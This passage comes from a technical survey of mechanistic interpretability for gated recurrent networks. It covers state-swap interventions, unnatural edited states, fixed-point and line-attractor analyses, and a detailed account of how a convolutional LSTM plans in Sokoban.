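The effect of swapping the cell depended on how far back the requested row was. When one network was asked for the row from two steps back, its output exactly matched the second input's row in 99.6% of cases. At other distances, the swap had almost no effect. All six networks followed the swapped cell at some distances, but those distances differed from network to network. In the weakest case, only 37% of the telling digits came from the second input.

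The swap is better evidence than setting the cell to zero because it shows both that the network needs the cell and what the cell contains. It also did little general damage, since accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points when the two correct rows had the same digit. Kavuncu and Hafez still describe what the cell holds as "resolved only in part". They don't know how the cell encodes a row or why training puts a given row in the cell in one network and in the stream in another.

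They also found that blocking the cell can have a large effect even when the cell isn't a long-term store. Other networks with the same design learned only to keep computing new rows. When Kavuncu and Hafez stopped the stream from receiving the cell's output for one repeat, every network got every row wrong 60 repeats in. The cell's contents were intact, but the next step of the computation needed the missing output. A large drop after an intervention therefore doesn't by itself show that the researcher removed a memory.

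### States the network never visits

An edited state may be one that no input could produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's natural states for some class all lie within a circle of radius 1, and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. They prove that swapping individual values will eventually produce an unnatural state for almost any shape the natural states form, and they measured the same kind of drift for three common types of intervention.

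Some impossible states are easy to recognise from the equations of gated units. A GRU state that starts at 0 always stays between −1 and 1, so adding 0.4 to a unit at 0.9 creates a value the network can never reach by itself. In an LSTM, the hidden value h is the output gate times tanh(c), so it must have the same sign as the cell value c and cannot be larger in magnitude than tanh(c). Editing h and c separately, as in the agreement study, can break this rule.

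An impossible state is harmless if the later weights cancel out its unnatural part, so that this part doesn't affect the output. It is misleading if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, and that pathway happens to produce the expected answer. The intervention then appears to confirm the hypothesis, although the network normally works in some other way. Giulianelli and colleagues had some protection against this, because their nudges were small and barely changed the predictions for other words.

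Researchers disagree about how often such false confirmations occur. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests ways of detecting them in real models with added pathways that have no effect on ordinary test prompts, so the misleading interventions are known. It also cites a proof that a flexible enough mapping can match any network to any algorithm. As with powerful probes, the more freedom an edit has, the less its success reveals about the network.

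The magnitude edit does fairly well by that standard. At 64 units, it has 34 learned numbers per unit, or 2,176 in total. That is fewer than the number of entries in the rotation used for the subspace swap, which failed.

### What a failed edit means

A failed edit can mean that the network doesn't use the information, or that the researcher changed it in the wrong way. If Csordás and colleagues had stopped after the first two rows of their table, they couldn't have explained how a 64-unit network did its task almost perfectly. Their method did find linear subspaces in equally small networks without feedback, so the failure came from how the original network stored its tokens, not from the search.

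In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) later found the magnitude edit incomplete for an LSTM that reads an English word as a series of speech sounds and then repeats it. Each sound changed the state less than the one before, as in an onion. But the direction of the change for a given sound also turned steadily with the sound's position, whereas in a pure onion it would stay the same.

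They call this pattern a spiral and built an edit that shrinks and rotates the vector for each sound. It replaced sounds more successfully than either swapping subspaces or the onion edit, although its scaling rule had fewer adjustable numbers than the onion edit's (896 against 1,024). All the edits start from the same kind of memory, so the differences in success come from the form of the edit.

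Momeni and colleagues' edits failed more often when the result would have been a sequence of sounds that English doesn't allow. The LSTM could repeat those sequences correctly when it read them normally, so the failures came from the edited states. The GRU study could not have found this effect because it used random sequences, in which every order of symbols was equally acceptable.

Information can also move within the state from one step to the next, as the agreement probes suggested. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, followed a single edit through a GRU that predicts the movement of two colliding discs. The edit changed a disc's velocity by shifting the 192-number state along four directions. After one step, those four directions contained only 0.8% to 13.7% of the difference the edit had made to the state, measured by squared length.

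The edit had moved to other directions in the state. To predict which ones, Chen and Liu multiplied the original four directions by the network's Jacobians, the tables of sensitivities also used to explain vanishing gradients. The predicted directions contained 87% to 97% of the difference after one step, and about as much after 12. Restarting the network with only the predicted change added to its original state usually reproduced most of the edit's effect on the discs' later movements. An LSTM gave similar results. A researcher who looked only at the original four directions would have concluded that the GRU had lost the edit after one step, even though the edit was still affecting its predictions.

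## Explaining whole trained networks

Chen and Liu could predict where their edit would move because a Jacobian describes how a network transforms any small change to its state. The Jacobian can also help explain a whole trained network. Researchers look for states in which the network can hold a memory unchanged, then study how inputs move it from one such state to another, without needing to know what each unit or gate stands for.

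### Finding where the state stays still

David Sussillo and Omri Barak set out this approach in 2013.

1. **Find the fixed points.** Hold the input constant, usually at zero, and search for states that the update leaves unchanged or almost unchanged.
2. **Linearise.** Near each fixed point, replace the full update with its Jacobian, which is accurate for small deviations.
3. **Look for slow directions.** In certain directions (the eigenvectors), the Jacobian simply multiplies a deviation by a number (the eigenvalue). If that number is close to 1, the deviation lasts for many steps, so the network can use that direction as a memory.

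For example, a single ungated unit with a recurrent weight of 2 and an input of 0 follows hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁). Starting from 0.5, its state moves to 0.76, 0.91 and 0.95, and settles at about 0.96. Starting from −0.5, it settles at about −0.96. The state 0 is also a fixed point. With one unit, the Jacobian is the slope of the update.

| Fixed point | Slope | A deviation of 0.01 after one step |
|---|---|---|
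| −0.96 | 0.17 | 0.0017 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.0017 |

The unit can therefore store a yes or no in the sign of its state. An input below about −1.9 flips the state from positive to negative, while the effect of a weaker input dies out within a few steps.

To store an amount, a unit can instead have a self-weight of 1. Only 0 is then an exact fixed point, but nearby states hardly move. For example, 0.1 becomes 0.0997 after one step. Small inputs therefore add up, so three inputs of 0.02 and one of −0.02 leave the state at about 0.04. In a larger network, a row of slow points like this is an approximate line attractor. The state can rest almost anywhere along the line and returns to it if pushed off.

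A GRU's update gate changes how fast the state moves, but not where the exact fixed points are. At a fixed point the candidate equals the old state, so mixing them in any proportion gives the same state. If the unit with a self-weight of 2 has an update gate of 0.1, its fixed points stay at −0.96, 0 and 0.96, but the slope at the outer two rises from 0.17 to 0.92. A deviation there takes about eight steps to halve, instead of less than one. The reset gate can move the fixed points because it alters the candidate, and an MGU's single gate acts as both the update gate and the reset gate.

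When the update gate is nearly closed, almost any state also changes slowly enough to be mistaken for a fixed point. Most searches accept approximate fixed points, so they may find many of them in a gated network.

### Sentiment networks that add up evidence

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained ungated networks, GRUs, LSTMs and update-gate networks, whose single gate mixes the old state with the candidate. They did not test MGUs, but the update-gate network is the closest of the four to one.

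The main example was an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance in its hidden states, whereas the states of an untrained LSTM spread over many more. Without input, the state almost stopped moving within a few steps. A search from many starting points found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a curve running from negative to positive predictions.

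Words such as "amazing" pushed the state towards the positive end and "horrible" towards the negative end, while neutral words had little effect, so the network kept a running balance of the evidence. This balance lies along a direction that combines many units, so such a network does not need a single sentiment neuron.

To measure how long the balance lasts, Maheswaranathan and colleagues convert each eigenvalue λ into a time constant, 1/|ln|λ||, the number of steps after which 37% of a deviation remains. The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100 each. By the end of an average Yelp review of 175 words, about 84% of the first word's effect would remain along the slowest direction and about 17% along each of the next two.

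The linear approximation worked well for one step at a time, with an error of around 10% of the length of the state vector. This measure makes the error look small, because most of the state carries over from the previous word. If a word moved the state by 20% of its length, a 10% error would be half of the movement.

Over a whole review the errors accumulated, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original. It is therefore not an adequate replacement for the LSTM, although a linear model trained directly on the task came within about 3% of the LSTM.

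The table compares the networks' accuracy with that of a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order.

| Classifier | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37% | 88.53% | 79.74% |
| Ungated network | 92.96% | 87.08% | 78.09% |
| Update-gate network | 95.67% | 87.96% | 77.74% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 86.86% | 80.25% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 86.93% | 80.09% |

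Nearly all the networks had the same kind of line, although the ungated network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation. But adding up positive and negative words is close to what a bag-of-words classifier does, and that classifier beat every network on IMDB. The task may have required the networks to learn little else.

A line attractor alone also can't explain how a network handles "not bad". In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), a GRU learned an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" reversed the meaning of the next four words. The GRU had both a line attractor and other directions in which the effect of "not" or "extremely" faded quickly. Those directions gave it a short-term memory of the context, separate from the running balance.

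### What different architectures share

The same team, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, tested more demanding uses of memory in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019). They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, using the same four architectures with different sizes, activation functions and random starts.

In one task, the network had to remember the latest value, 1 or −1, from each of three inputs. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of values, arranged like the corners of a cube. Between them were saddle points, which attract the state from some directions and repel it in others, and so steer it to the right corner when an input changes. In another task, the networks had to produce a sine wave whose frequency was set by a constant input, and all the architectures did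 this by rotating the state around a fixed point.

The third task was to add up one noisy signal while ignoring another. Every architecture formed an approximate line attractor. The ungated networks held the total in one slow direction, while the gated ones spread it over several. Gates may cause this spread, since any unit that keeps most of its old state can contribute an eigenvalue near 1.

The architectures mostly shared the arrangement of fixed points and the general way they solved each task, but differed in how many slow directions they used and in the exact shape of the paths their states followed. These differences made a standard measure of similarity between states misleading. In one example, a trained tanh network scored as more similar to an untrained network than to a trained one with a different activation function.

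This evidence is much broader than a study of one network can provide. However, the comparison of fixed points for the three-input task left out networks with an unusual number of them. These were less than 10% of the total, but they are the most likely to solve the task differently. The arrangement of fixed points also does not depend on the task alone, since the activation function affected it in the adding task.

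### More classes than resting points

Networks that sort requests to a voice assistant have a less tidy structure. In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) trained ungated networks, GRUs and LSTMs to recognise seven intents, such as playing music or asking about the weather. Earlier work on text classification suggested that the states would occupy six dimensions, one fewer than the number of classes. With 20 hidden units, four dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the states of the GRU and the ungated network, and five did so for the LSTM.

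As a network read a sentence, its state moved outwards from the starting point, and sentences with the same intent ended close together. But the fixed points did not form a line, and there were fewer stable ones than intents.

| Network | Units | Stable points | Saddle points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungated | 10 | 5 | 16 |
| Ungated | 16 | 4 | 9 |
| GRU | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| GRU | 16 | 3 | 4 |

Unless the search missed some fixed points, these networks cannot be recognising intents by settling into a different resting state for each of the seven. The requests are short, so the networks may produce their output while the state is still changing. In that case, the fixed points would help explain which way the state moves, but not the final output.

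The training data also shaped the result. On a set of airline enquiries, about 74% of which concerned flights, a GRU reached 93.7% accuracy overall. Common intents formed separate groups of states, but most rare ones merged into one dense region. The GRU recognised none of the test enquiries about meals, an intent with only six training examples. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues could therefore link this failure, which was not apparent from the overall accuracy, to the merged states.

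### Networks that keep moving

An analysis of fixed points found with zero input can miss the mechanism altogether. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate systems that switch randomly between hidden states and produce different symbols in each. The networks received random noise as input. They had no gates and used an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so the results are not direct evidence about LSTMs or GRUs.

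Without noise, every state converged to a single fixed point, which can't explain how a network switches between several states. With noise, the state circled along a closed path. It moved slowly through some regions, each of which made a different output more likely, and quickly between them. A small group of units, which Torre and colleagues call "kick neurons", started the quick moves. Linearising around the fixed point gave them little insight, so they studied short runs from many places along the path.

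This mechanism depended on the noise, but an analysis that sets the input to zero removes the noise. The same problem could arise in a gated network whose gates respond strongly to its inputs.

### Small movements can carry the message

Many of these studies describe a state by the few directions that contain most of its variation. Reddy (2026), in *Auditing Finite-Lag Statistics of Recurrent Representations*, shows why the small amount of variation left over can still matter. Reddy trained ungated, GRU and LSTM networks with 64 units to store eight patterns of four bits each and repeat them after a delay, a task similar to the repeat task on which small GRUs learned onion representations.

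Reddy paused a network while it was storing a sequence and tried all 16 possible next patterns. The average of the 16 resulting movements is the part of each movement that can be predicted from the current state without knowing the input. The rest depends on which pattern arrives.

For example, suppose one input would move a unit by 0.9 and another, equally likely, would move it by 0.5. The average, 0.7, is the predictable part. Measured by squared length, it accounts for 0.49 of an average total of 0.53, or 92%. The remainder, 0.2 for one input and −0.2 for the other, is small but identifies which input arrived.

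| Network | Predictable share before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ungated | 65.7% | 54.9% |
| GRU | 26.5% | 94.7% |
| LSTM | 27.4% | 93.8% |

Training therefore made the gated networks' movements much more predictable from their current state, but made the ungated network's movements less predictable. For the LSTM, a linear probe on the whole movement identified all four bits of the new pattern 80.4% of the time. When Reddy subtracted the predictable part, leaving only about 6% of the movement, the probe was right every time.

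A summary that keeps 95% of the variance could discard a remainder of this size. Reddy did not test whether the network retains the information or uses it later, and the evidence comes from one artificial task with five networks of each type. The result is still a good reason not to assume that the largest movements carry the most important information.

When researchers can't try every possible input, they commonly estimate how a state moves from where similar states went next. Reddy also found that, at one standard setting, this method overestimated the squared length of the GRU's and the LSTM's movements by a factor of 1.88, because it mixed up the network's movement with the distance between the similar states. Using only very close neighbours removed most of the error.

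### Policies that settle into loops

A network that controls an agent also affects its own future inputs. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied ungated networks, GRUs and Mamba models that navigated mazes or played simple video games. When an agent reached its goal, they returned it to the start without resetting the network's memory, so the agent could use what it had learned when it tried again.

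Once an agent had found a good route, its hidden state usually followed a closed loop that repeated on every attempt. After a small disturbance, the state returned to the loop. Such a loop, called a limit cycle, is closely related to a fixed point because the state is the same each time the agent returns to the start.

Li and colleagues prove that if the inputs repeat and the network shrinks differences between states at every step, its state must settle into a loop. When they started a GRU from 100,000 random states and replayed the observations from one route, many runs settled into loops that would have produced the wrong actions, so a loop alone is not evidence that the network has stored a useful route.

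Some agents were slow to return to their loop after a disturbance. In *Bossfight* and *Bigfish*, two games with moving enemies or fish, the effects could last much longer.

An intervention on a GRU gives better evidence that the state contains the route. The agent could see only the nine squares around it, so it normally had to explore the maze. Li and colleagues took the hidden state from an agent that had already solved the maze and inserted it at the start of a new run. They then repeated the test after randomising the directions in the state that correlated most strongly with the shape of the agent's route.

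| Starting state | Typical steps until the agent settled on a route |
|---|---|
| Empty memory | about 250 |
| Complete solved state | about 50 |
| Solved state, only the key directions kept | about 50 |
| Solved state, only the key directions randomised | about 250 |

When the researchers randomised everything in the state except the key directions, the agent was as fast as with the complete solved state. The loss in the last row therefore can't be explained by the disruption that an unnatural, partly randomised state might cause. The key directions probably contain the information the agent needs to follow the route.

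The figures are the peaks of histograms, and the test covered only GRU agents in mazes. It did not show how the GRU turns stored information into individual moves.

### A network that plans in Sokoban

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete account of a gated network, explaining how its weights form a plan and how the network turns that plan into moves. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. The network learned by trial and error, with no planning procedure built in.

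The network has three layers of convolutional LSTMs. In an ordinary LSTM, each hidden unit is one number, but here each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a map with one number for every square of the board. Small grids of weights, called kernels, update each square from its neighbourhood, and the same kernels apply everywhere on the board. All three layers update three times before each move, so the network performs nine rounds of computation in sequence.

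Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 hidden channels and sorted them by what they seemed to represent.

| What the channels represent | Number |
|---|---|
| Future path of a box, in one direction | 20 |
| Future path of the player, in one direction | 10 |
| Paths in several directions combined | 29 |
| The player's next move | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the player | 8 |
| No clear meaning | 21 |

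The 59 channels in the first three rows are path channels. A high value on a square of a "box right" channel means the player will push a box right when one is on that square. Some channels hold moves up to about ten steps ahead, and others hold later ones. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

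Suppose a box is on square 2 of a clear row, and its target is on square 5. The box needs a push to the right from squares 2, 3 and 4. In simplified form, the network finds this path as follows:

1. **Start at both ends.** Kernels that receive the image of the board activate the "box right" channel at the box (square 2) and next to the target (square 4).
2. **Extend the path.** Other kernels extend the path forwards from square 2 and backwards from square 4, so both reach square 3. Separate kernels add turns, but they are weaker, so the network tends to continue straight ahead.
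3. **Stop at obstacles.** Negative values stop the path at walls and keep it from running past the target.
4. **Remove dead ends.** If a path hits a wall, the same extension kernels spread the negative value back along it, which lets an alternative path grow.
5. **Choose between paths.** Channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square, so the strongest direction wins.
6. **Move.** Further channels pick out the next step at the player's position and pass it to the output.

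Several experiments support this account. When the researchers removed the kernels through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, two competing paths both stayed active. When they changed negative values at walls to positive ones, the network tried to plan a path through a wall. Across 512 levels, this change stopped a plan from being erased in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels, but only 48.9% for the short-term ones. Negative values in the short-term channels also help choose between paths, which may explain the lower figure.

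The account also predicts that a head start can make the network choose the longer of two paths. The network usually takes the shorter one but, on this account, only because shorter paths take fewer updates to complete. When the researchers gave it a 13-step path and a 7-step path, each with two squares left to complete, it chose the longer one. Although its training reward had penalised every step, the network had learned to prefer paths that it could complete in fewer updates.

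Taufeeque and colleagues used the explanation to repair a failure. On boards much larger than those in training, the network's plans faded before they reached the target. The original network solved a zigzag level only up to 15 squares wide. Making the kernels that maintain the hidden state 20% stronger let it solve versions up to 25 squares wide.

### Testing the path channels

To test whether the path channels store the plan between moves, the researchers erased what each channel had carried over from the previous step. Erasing all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which reduced the share by 41.3%.

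They also edited channels to make the player take a different move from the one the network had chosen.

| What the researchers edited | Edits that worked |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels, whole-board signal | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels, player's square | 98.9% |
| Box paths and player paths | 88.1% |
| Box paths | 86.3% |
| Player paths | 53.2% |
| Box paths, using an earlier probe | 82.5% |
| Player paths, using an earlier probe | 20.7% |

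The high scores for the next-move channels mainly confirm that these channels control the output. The scores for box paths are better evidence of planning. The player-path score is lower partly because those channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when the player was pushing one. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that correlated with the plan without controlling it.

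### What the gates do

The Sokoban network's gates are easy to misread because its equations use *i* for the candidate and *j* for the input gate. Its output gate uses a tanh, so it can be negative and reverse the sign of what the cell stores. Much of the plan-building happens in this gate, which receives the signals that start, extend and stop a path.

To measure each part's importance, the researchers replaced its values with their average at the first of the three updates before every move.

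| Part replaced by its average | Fall in levels solved |
|---|---|
| Forget gate | 2.66% |
| Cell state | 21.28% |
| Input gate, candidate, output gate or hidden state (each tested separately) | 100% |

The forget gate was the most important gate in several of the ablation studies, but it hardly mattered in this network. The network stores its plan mainly in the hidden state, which the kernels read and rebuild at every update. It also receives the whole board as input before every move, so it needs to store less information about the level.

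The test shows that the forget gate rarely needs to respond to what is happening on the board. The researchers found one exception, in channels that build up the signal for the next move. A gate fixed at its average still removes some of the cell's contents at every step, so the test does not show that the network could do without forgetting.

### What remains unexplained

A correct label can leave much of a channel's behaviour unexplained, so the gaps in the explanation extend beyond the 21 channels without a clear meaning. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's values from the board and the moves that followed. The correlation was 0.66 for box-path channels and 0.51 for player-path channels, so the predictions accounted for about 44% and 26% of the variation. These figures are lower bounds, because their simple model could not represent rejected plans or gradual changes.

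The account also doesn't explain when the network switches from one box to another. Sometimes a tiny change, such as moving the player by one square, changes its plan for no apparent reason. Someone using the account could therefore explain how the network builds many of its plans, but couldn't always predict which plan it will choose.

### How far one network can speak for others

A single well-understood network shows that gated networks can be readable, but not how many are. This one was an unusually promising candidate because earlier probes had already found plans in its states. Its 3 × 3 kernels are also small enough to inspect, and its channels are maps of the board that researchers can compare directly with the game, a layout that the weights of an ordinary LSTM lack.

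The main findings extend to other networks of the same design. The researchers trained four more from different random starts, labelled their channels automatically, and found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each, compared with 38 in the original. All four had kernels that extend paths, and most had clear suppression between directions. The plan-building method is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but all five networks had the same architecture and learned the same game.

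The role of the gates is less likely to carry over to other networks, because even two LSTMs can use the same gate very differently. In the language model that Lakretz and colleagues studied, the number units needed forget gates near 1 to remember whether a subject was plural. The Sokoban network keeps its plan by repeatedly rebuilding it, and almost any constant memory of the cell may be enough for that.

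The comparison of thousands of small networks shows that certain arrangements of fixed points recur across architectures, but it doesn't trace how particular gates and weights produce them. Researchers can look for these arrangements in a new network. To find out whether it works the same way, they would still have to identify the relevant states and change them, as in the Sokoban study.
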